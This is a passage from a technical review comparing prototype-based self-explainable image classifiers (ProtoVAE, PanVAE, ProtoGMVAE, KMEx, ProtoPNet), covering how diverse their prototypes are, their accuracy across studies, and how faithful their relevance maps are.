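At short distances, ProtoVAE behaves much like a true mixture. At long distances, which are likely in a space with hundreds of dimensions, it draws an image towards all the prototypes of its class almost equally. If the shares were exactly equal, the KL term would be smallest with every prototype at the average of the class's codes. Gautam and colleagues saw this collapse when they removed the orthonormality term. The objection is therefore partly right, because the KL term does little to spread the prototypes out and may push them together.

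### Rewarding volume instead of right angles

Kjærsgaard and colleagues argue that prototypes can be orthogonal and still occupy a small region of the data. Their model, PanVAE, keeps ProtoVAE's architecture and its other two loss terms but replaces orthonormality with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{vol}}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\det(\Phi_k^{T}\Phi_k)}}$$

The square root is the volume of the slanted box whose edges are the prototype vectors of class $k$. The loss keeps falling as this volume grows, so it sets no fixed distance at which the prototypes stop moving apart. But the vectors start at the origin, so moving all of a class's prototypes away from the origin also increases the volume without separating them.

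In one experiment on FashionMNIST, Kjærsgaard and colleagues multiplied each model's diversity loss by 100. ProtoVAE's prototypes for sneakers, bags and ankle boots barely changed, while PanVAE's became more varied. The simplex calculation predicts the ProtoVAE result, because a heavier weight only enforces the same distance more strictly.

They measured coverage on the bag class, with five prototypes per model. For each prototype, they marked the 100 most similar images on a two-dimensional map of the latent space. They drew the tightest convex outline around all the marked images and compared its area with the area of an outline around the whole class. PanVAE covered 77% of the class's area and ProtoVAE covered 33%. The difference is large, but it comes from a single class, and reducing 256 dimensions to two distorts distances. A few unusual images can also make an outline much larger.

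The Davies–Bouldin index provides broader evidence. It compares how widely images scatter around their nearest prototype with how far apart the prototypes are, and lower scores are better. PanVAE scored better than ProtoVAE on all four datasets, narrowly on MNIST (1.13 against 1.21) and clearly on QuickDraw (1.82 against 2.57), with about the same accuracy.

Kjærsgaard and colleagues also tested whether more varied prototypes help under-represented groups. They trained both models on UTK Face, about 20,000 face photographs with labels for sex and race, with men and women as the classes:

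| | ProtoVAE | PanVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, everyone | 95.08% | 95.42% |
| Accuracy, White men (23% of the data) | 96.35% | 95.21% |
| Accuracy, Black women (9% of the data) | 91.67% | 94.90% |
| Gap in points | 4.69 | 0.32 |

Most of the narrowing comes from a gain of 3.2 points for Black women, but White men lose 1.1 points. Kjærsgaard and colleagues acknowledge this drop and say that the choice should depend on whom the model is meant to serve. They report separate results only for these two groups, so the effect on others is unknown. The volume loss also rewards any visual variation, including background and pose. They used cropped and aligned faces to reduce this problem, but warn that visual variety will not always match demographic variety.

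PanVAE also addresses a limitation of ProtoVAE that Gautam and colleagues concede. ProtoVAE gives every class the same number of prototypes, even though handwritten 4s vary more than 1s. In PanVAE, with enough weight on the volume loss, surplus prototypes move away from the data entirely, and users can then delete them. On MNIST, this removed one of the prototypes for the digit 9.

### Prototypes as a model of the data

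Blanchard and colleagues think a separate diversity loss is the wrong approach. In their model, ProtoGMVAE, the prototypes are the centres of a true Gaussian mixture that describes the whole dataset, and are not tied to fixed classes. The encoder estimates the probability that an image came from each component, and a linear layer computes the class from these probabilities. A prototype in an empty region describes no images, so the training objective itself favours spreading the prototypes over the data. On FashionMNIST, the model used only 6 of its 100 prototypes for trousers, which all look similar, and left more for varied classes such as dresses.

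The odd-and-even digit experiment was designed to test coverage. Each class combined five digits, so a good set of prototypes should include every digit. ProtoGMVAE's prototypes did, but ProtoVAE's mostly decoded into abstract shapes and sat mainly at the edges of the digit clusters. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that classification pushed them there, since the edges are farthest from the wrong class. The orthonormality term may also have contributed, because it is meant to keep all the prototypes of a class within a distance of 1 from their mean, and here they had to cover five separate clusters.

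They also measured how much the decoded prototypes of a class differ from each other, as the variance of their pixels:

| Variance within classes | ProtoVAE | PanVAE | ProtoGMVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0525 | 0.0574 | 0.0751 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.0448 | 0.0659 | 0.0791 |
| SVHN | 0.0006 | 0.0022 | 0.0057 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0069 | 0.0076 | 0.0110 |

ProtoVAE has the lowest variance on every dataset, and its SVHN prototypes are nearly identical. But prototypes that decode into noise can raise the variance. PanVAE's SVHN figure was 0.0265, by far the highest, until Blanchard and colleagues removed such prototypes. Blur also lowers the variance, so the measure partly reflects how sharp the pictures are.

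The pixel difference between each image and its closest prototype is a better check because noise can't improve it. ProtoGMVAE did best on this measure too. PanVAE beat ProtoVAE on MNIST (0.0067 against 0.0086) and slightly on FashionMNIST, but did slightly worse on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Blanchard and colleagues found that some of PanVAE's prototypes sat at the borders of the classes and represented very few images, so spreading prototypes out evidently doesn't guarantee that they end up where the images are.

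ProtoGMVAE trades some accuracy for its coverage. It trails ProtoVAE by 0.3 points on both MNIST and FashionMNIST, 2.2 on SVHN and 2.6 on CIFAR-10. Blanchard and colleagues consider this trade acceptable. They explain that ProtoGMVAE keeps similar-looking images close together even when they belong to different classes, which makes those classes harder to separate.

### Why ProtoVAE still scored well on diversity

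The 2023 re-evaluation seems to contradict these findings. Gautam and colleagues proposed a diversity score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and ProtoVAE scored 0.014 on all seven datasets. ProtoPNet scored 0.172 on MNIST and 0.715 on CelebA, and FLINT's scores were above 0.9. Only KMEx did better than ProtoVAE on most datasets. Its prototypes are the centres of clusters in an ordinary classifier's latent space.

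The score compares each prototype with all the prototypes, including itself, using the model's own similarity function $s$:

$$\frac{1}{KM\log(KM)}\sum_{p}H\Big(\mathrm{softmax}\big(s(p,q)\big)_{q}\Big)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ run over all $KM$ prototypes. The softmax turns the similarities of prototype $p$ into probabilities, and the entropy $H$ measures how evenly they are spread. If a prototype is far more similar to itself than to any other, nearly all the probability falls on one entry and the entropy is close to zero.

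No image appears in this formula, so it is possible to predict ProtoVAE's score from geometry alone. Take 50 prototypes in ten classes, with the classes far apart and $\epsilon=0.0001$ in the similarity formula. Before normalisation, the softmax gives each prototype a value of 10,000 for itself, about 1 for each of the 45 prototypes in other classes, and a value for the other four in its own class that depends on their distance:

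| Distance between prototypes of the same class | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| 0 (complete collapse) | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 |
| $\sqrt2$ | 0.013 |
| Unlimited | 0.013 |

The simplex gives about 0.013 whatever the prototypes cover, close to the reported 0.014. Moving the prototypes farther apart hardly changes the score. This also explains why ProtoVAE scored the same on handwritten digits, photographs and faces, and why it did as well on STL-10, with 64% of its prototypes ghosted, as on MNIST, with none. The score shows that ProtoVAE avoids collapse, but not whether its prototypes have good coverage.

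Gautam and colleagues say the score is only an internal check of how well a model meets its own definition of diversity. On STL-10, for example, the score worsened from 0.014 to 0.019 when they replaced ProtoVAE's prototypes with cluster centres from its latent space, even though they judged the new prototypes to be visibly more diverse.

Gautam and colleagues also ran a test that does involve images, and ProtoVAE did fairly well. They used CelebA, which labels each face with 40 yes-or-no attributes. They trained models with different numbers of prototypes, found the training photograph nearest to each prototype, and compared how the attributes occur together in those photographs with how they occur together in the whole training set. ProtoVAE matched the training set steadily better as the number of prototypes rose, while ProtoPNet had the worst match of the models tested. This is evidence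 that ProtoVAE's prototypes cover the training data, although it concerns the photographs nearest to the prototypes and not the decoded pictures that ProtoVAE shows its users.

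## Trustworthiness: accuracy and the quality of the explanations

Gautam and colleagues call a self-explainable model trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

1. **Accuracy:** it performs as well as its closest black-box counterpart.
2. **Stability:** similar images yield similar explanations.
3. **Faithfulness:** the explanations represent the real contribution of the input features to the prediction.

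### Accuracy in the original paper

The black-box counterpart in the ProtoVAE paper has the same encoder as ProtoVAE, followed by a linear classifier. It trains on the classification loss alone. The authors also rebuilt ProtoPNet and FLINT around this encoder and averaged four runs of each model:

| Accuracy, 2022 | Black box | ProtoVAE | ProtoPNet | FLINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.4% | 94.7% | 99.4% |
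| FashionMNIST | 91.5% | 91.9% | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9% | 84.6% | 67.8% | 79.6% |
| QuickDraw | 86.7% | 87.5% | 58.7% | 82.6% |
| SVHN | 92.3% | 92.2% | 88.6% | 90.8% |

ProtoVAE beat the black box on four datasets and trailed it by 0.1 points on SVHN, which is less than the variation between runs. Gautam and colleagues write that it did better on all the datasets. This is wrong, but it hardly matters because their definition only requires ProtoVAE to match the black box. They credit the gains to the flexible prototypes and the regularising effect of the VAE. Training length may also have contributed, since on QuickDraw ProtoVAE trained for 10 epochs and the black box for 4.

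In *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024) independently tested ProtoVAE against their own model, GdVAE, and a black-box classifier. GdVAE is a variational autoencoder with one prototype per class, and they retrained ProtoVAE with the same compact encoder. ProtoVAE's accuracy was 99.1% on MNIST and 96.6% on CelebA, compared with 99.3% and 96.7% for the black box. On CIFAR-10, ProtoVAE reached 76.6% and the black box 69.0%, but the black box was trained without ProtoVAE's preprocessing and data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). Adding these to GdVAE raised its accuracy from 65.1% to 76.8%, so they probably account for ProtoVAE's lead too.

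ProtoVAE's advantage over ProtoPNet in the ProtoVAE paper is much larger, at 29 points on QuickDraw. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to ProtoPNet having to use training examples as prototypes, too few of which represent their class well. However, they ran ProtoPNet with the learning rates and loss weights from the ProtoPNet paper, which was about recognising birds, so poor tuning could also explain the gap.

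### How the ranking changed

A year later, the re-evaluation by Gautam and colleagues gave a different ranking. The last column shows their new method, KMEx:

| Accuracy, 2023 | ResNet34 black box | ProtoVAE | ProtoPNet | KMEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 92.4% | 92.7% | 92.4% | 92.3% |
| SVHN | 92.6% | 93.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
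| STL-10 | 91.8% | 85.6% | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| QuickDraw | 86.5% | 85.1% | 87.8% | 86.6% |
| CelebA | 98.5% | 98.6% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

ProtoPNet now beat ProtoVAE on SVHN, CIFAR-10, STL-10 and QuickDraw. Its rise from 58.7% to 87.8% on QuickDraw undermines the original explanation for its poor results, because it still took its prototypes from the training data and had only five per class instead of ten. ProtoPNet also now used a ResNet34 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and averaged each image's grid of patch vectors into one vector before comparing it with the prototypes. The results don't show which of these two changes helped more.

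ProtoVAE used small encoders on the first four datasets, while the black box used a different backbone, which partly explains ProtoVAE's lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 and higher accuracy on SVHN. On the three datasets where both models used ResNet34, ProtoVAE scored 6.2 points below the black box on STL-10, 1.4 below on QuickDraw and 0.1 above on CelebA. The STL-10 result is the clearest case of ProtoVAE failing the accuracy condition set in its own paper.

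ProtoVAE may benefit less than other models from large pretrained encoders. In the original paper, using a pretrained ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy from 84.6% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 87.5% to 86.3% on QuickDraw, possibly because the reconstruction and KL terms force the encoder to reorganise what it learned in pretraining. Losing that knowledge would be especially harmful on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images.

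ProtoPNet's scores also vary widely between studies:

| ProtoPNet's accuracy | MNIST | FashionMNIST | QuickDraw | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoVAE paper, 2022 | 94.7% | 85.4% | 58.7% | not tested |
| Re-evaluation, 2023 | 99.4% | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.1% |
| Kjærsgaard and colleagues, 2024 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 58.7% | not tested |
| Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026 | 99.4% | not tested | not tested | 72.7% |

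Kjærsgaard and colleagues built on ProtoVAE's public code, so their matching 58.7% on QuickDraw may not be an independent confirmation. On STL-10, Boubekki and Clemmensen followed the training recipe of the re-evaluation, but their ProtoPNet scored 15 points lower than the re-evaluation's, and their ordinary ResNet34 scored 86.1% rather than 91.8%. Differences this large between runs of nominally the same method make any ranking of ProtoVAE and ProtoPNet by accuracy unreliable.

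### Prototypes without special training

KMEx, short for K-Means Explainer, avoids most of these difficulties by starting from a trained classifier. It keeps the encoder unchanged and runs k-means clustering on the codes of each class's training images. K-means assigns every code to the nearest of a few centres, moves each centre to the average of its codes, and repeats until the centres stop moving. These centres become the prototypes. KMEx then replaces the original linear classifier with a simpler rule, which gives each new image the class of the centre nearest to its code. KMEx has no decoder, so it shows users the training image closest to each centre.

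KMEx's accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original ResNet34's on all seven datasets. In a preliminary test on the CUB-200 bird dataset, KMEx scored 78.4% using whole images, against 78.6% for the black-box model. A version that predicted the species by combining votes from image patches scored 70.0%.

KMEx and the original network can classify an image differently even if their accuracy is similar. KMEx explains its own nearest-centre decisions, so it cannot explain the original network's prediction for such an image.

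KMEx was also much faster to train. Gautam and colleagues timed full training on an ordinary graphics card, a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti:

| Training time in minutes | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMEx, with ResNet34 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 66 |
| ProtoPNet | 60 | 107 | 12 | 348 |
| ProtoVAE | 84 | 105 | 13 | 748 |

Part of the gap comes from the training schedule, which gave ProtoVAE twice as many epochs as KMEx. ProtoVAE took 84 minutes to train on MNIST despite its small encoder. FLINT took only 7 minutes, so self-explainable models don't have to be this slow to train. Once trained, ProtoVAE is about as fast as KMEx, needing around 0.01 seconds per image on the smaller datasets.

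ProtoVAE's failures to converge with larger encoders are a more serious practical problem than its speed. Encoder size may not be the only cause, because ProtoVAE trained successfully with ResNet-18 on all five original datasets. The loss weights may also contribute. Users who already have a good classifier can avoid both problems by using KMEx, but they lose the decoded prototypes.

### How relevance propagation makes a map

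A prototype's decoded picture is the same for every input. To show which parts of a particular image made it similar to a prototype, ProtoVAE uses layer-wise relevance propagation. This method starts with a score at the end of the network and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. If neuron $i$ contributed $z_{ij}$ to the total input $z_j$ of neuron $j$, it receives

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}R_j$$

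where $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$. For example, if two neurons contributed 4 and 2 to a neuron with a relevance of 3, they receive 2 and 1.

In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) adapted the method to ProtoPNet. Their prototypical relevance propagation starts with a prototype's similarity score and assigns all of it to the best-matching position in the grid. It then divides the score among the 128 numbers at that position, giving more to those closest to the prototype's values, and propagates these shares back to the pixels.

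One test of the maps used photographs of American traffic signs with a misleading clue added. Every stop sign in the training set had a yellow square on it, like a sticky note. ProtoPNet learned to depend on the square, recognising all the stop signs that had one but only 6.5% of those without. ProtoPNet's own heat maps suggested that two of the ten stop-sign prototypes might have picked up part of the square. Deleting those two cut accuracy on signs with the square to 21.6%, but retraining the last layer brought it back to 88.8%, so the other prototypes must also have carried information about the square.

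In a second version, half of the stop signs had the square. ProtoPNet's heat maps highlighted areas near it, while the new maps highlighted the square itself for all ten prototypes, though more strongly for some than for others. This is good evidence for the new maps because the researchers knew where the misleading clue was. They concluded that self-explainable models were "still very far" from giving explanations of the required quality.

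ProtoVAE has no grid, so its maps start from the 256 or 512 numbers in an image's mean code $\mu$. Each dimension $c$ receives

$$\gamma_c=\frac{1}{(\mu_c-\phi_c)^2+\eta}$$

where $\phi$ is the prototype and $\eta$ is a small positive constant. The encoder's layers then pass these values back to the pixels.

This starting rule strongly favours the dimensions that match best. With squared differences of 0.01, 1 and 4 and a negligible $\eta$, the first dimension gets about 99% of the relevance. But a dimension can match closely without being informative about the class. For example, a dimension that is near zero for every image and prototype always matches. The similarity score depends only on the total distance, so there is no single correct way to divide it among dimensions.

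The maps are also post-hoc explanations of the encoder, and a different propagation rule would give a different map for the same prediction. ProtoVAE uses the similarity scores to make predictions, but not the maps. Calling the whole model self-explainable obscures this difference.

Some of the maps look sensible, but measurements are needed to tell whether the highlighted pixels mattered, because people can find an explanation for many highlighted shapes. For a QuickDraw sketch of a dog, Gautam and colleagues linked the legs to an ant prototype, the face to an apple and the ears to a cat. They also describe an area near an aeroplane's wheels as resembling a horse.

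### Testing the maps by hiding pixels

The ProtoVAE paper's first two measures hide the half of the pixels that a map ranks as least relevant to a prototype. If $s$ is the similarity score before hiding them and $s^{50\%}$ the score afterwards, then

$$\mathrm{Average\ Drop}=100\times\mathrm{mean}\left(\frac{\max(0,\,s-s^{50\%})}{s}\right)$$

where the mean covers every combination of image and prototype. Average Increase is the share of these combinations in which the score rises. A low drop and a high increase count as good:

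| | Drop, ProtoPNet | Drop, ProtoVAE | Increase, ProtoPNet | Increase, ProtoVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| FashionMNIST | 7.2 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| QuickDraw | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| SVHN | 5.4 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

ProtoVAE had the lower drop on every dataset except SVHN. But the comparison lacks a baseline that hides random pixels, so a low drop could mean that the scores change little whichever pixels are hidden. On MNIST, Gautam and colleagues replaced the hidden pixels with zeros. If zero meant black, many of these replacements would have changed nothing, because most of each picture is already black.

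Average Increase has another weakness. If the hidden pixels contributed nothing, the score should stay the same. A rise means that those pixels had been lowering the score, or that the model reacts oddly to damaged images.

The relevance ordering test starts with random noise and restores an image's pixels, beginning with those that the relevance map ranks highest. If the map is good, the model's probability for the predicted class should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve. The baseline restores the pixels in random order. In the 2022 test, which used 100 images per dataset, ProtoVAE did better than ProtoPNet on MNIST, QuickDraw and SVHN. On MNIST, ProtoPNet's maps did worse than the random baseline.

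The 2023 re-evaluation gave a much less favourable picture:

| Area under the curve, 2023 | MNIST | STL-10 | QuickDraw | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 black box | 0.397 | 0.466 | 0.688 | 0.671 |
| KMEx | 0.401 | 0.454 | 0.686 | 0.616 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.572 | 0.445 | 0.667 | 0.698 |
| ProtoVAE | 0.200 | 0.113 | 0.129 | 0.832 |

ProtoVAE had the best score on CelebA and also did well on SVHN, with 0.680 against the black box's 0.318. On MNIST, ProtoVAE's maps did worse than a random order.

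The 2023 version runs the same test in the opposite direction, starting with the full image and replacing the least relevant pixels with noise first. When 30% of the image is visible, both versions keep the 30% that the map ranks highest and fill the rest with noise. The curves are mirror images with the same area, so the direction can't explain the reversal.

Other changes between the two tests might explain the difference in results. The 2022 test averaged over the maps of all the prototypes, while the later one used only those of the most similar prototypes. The propagation rules also differed, and both models had new training settings. ProtoPNet also had a new backbone and compared whole images. Gautam and colleagues did not test these changes separately.

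A low area can have causes other than a bad map. ProtoVAE's scores on STL-10 and QuickDraw are close to the 0.1 that an even guess among ten classes would give, so its confidence must have dropped sharply after very little noise. The maps may have ranked important pixels too low, or the model may be unusually sensitive to noise. On MNIST, the comparison with a random order suggests that the maps are the cause, because both curves come from the same model. CelebA has only two classes, which makes high areas easier to reach.

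The similarity formula also affects relevance ordering results. When Gautam and colleagues tried several formulas in KMEx, the best results came from those whose similarity values keep changing at long distances. ProtoVAE's formula flattens out towards zero at such distances. This can't fully explain ProtoVAE's low scores, since ProtoPNet uses the same formula.

### Stability remains untested

Both versions of the relevance ordering test measure faithfulness. They take one image and one map and check whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction. The 2023 paper presents the test as a measure of how robust the explanations are, but it doesn't measure stability, because neither version compares the explanations of two similar images. Average Drop and Average Increase don't measure stability either.

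A direct test of stability would be to change an image slightly, for example by shifting it one pixel or compressing it, and measure how much the map and the ranking of prototypes change. Researchers already score stability separately for part-based models, as in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025). For ProtoVAE, Gautam and colleagues instead argue that variational training makes the codes and the decoder more robust, though they acknowledge that the model remains vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

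### Should the maps match another model's?

In the 2023 paper, Gautam and colleagues changed the definition of trustworthiness. The explanations of a self-explainable model now had to match those of its black-box counterpart, as its accuracy already did. To measure this, they made a relevance map for each model's prediction, ignored whether the relevance was positive or negative, and scaled each map so that its values added up to 1. They then calculated the KL divergence between the two maps:

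| Divergence from ResNet34's maps | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | QuickDraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMEx | 0.130 | 0.105 | 0.115 | 0.117 | 0.088 |
| ProtoVAE | 0.656 | 0.667 | 0.431 | 0.605 | 0.716 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.749 | 1.071 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.898 |

KMEx performs best by a wide margin, as Gautam and colleagues expected, because it reuses the black box's encoder. They argue that the measure becomes important when a method converts an existing network into a self-explainable one. That is reasonable for KMEx, since its users want to keep what the original network learned. Boubekki and Clemmensen similarly warn that insights from a model with a different architecture may not apply to the classifier it is meant to explain or replace.

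The measure is unsuitable for ProtoVAE because it scores maps by what ResNet34 used. ProtoVAE makes its own predictions, so a faithful map should show what ProtoVAE used. Suppose ResNet34 recognised stop signs by a yellow square and ProtoVAE recognised them by their shape. An accurate map of ProtoVAE's reasoning would then score badly, while a map that wrongly highlighted the square would score well.

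The numbers are also hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two separately trained ResNet34s differ. If they differed by 0.6, ProtoVAE's results would be unremarkable. On all the datasets in the table except QuickDraw, ProtoVAE had a different encoder from the black box, so some difference was inevitable.

The traffic-sign experiment is a better way to test faithfulness. The network's accuracy collapsed without the yellow square, which proved that the network depended on it, so the researchers could check whether the maps showed that dependence. Gautam and colleagues did not repeat this experiment with ProtoVAE in either the original paper or the re-evaluation.
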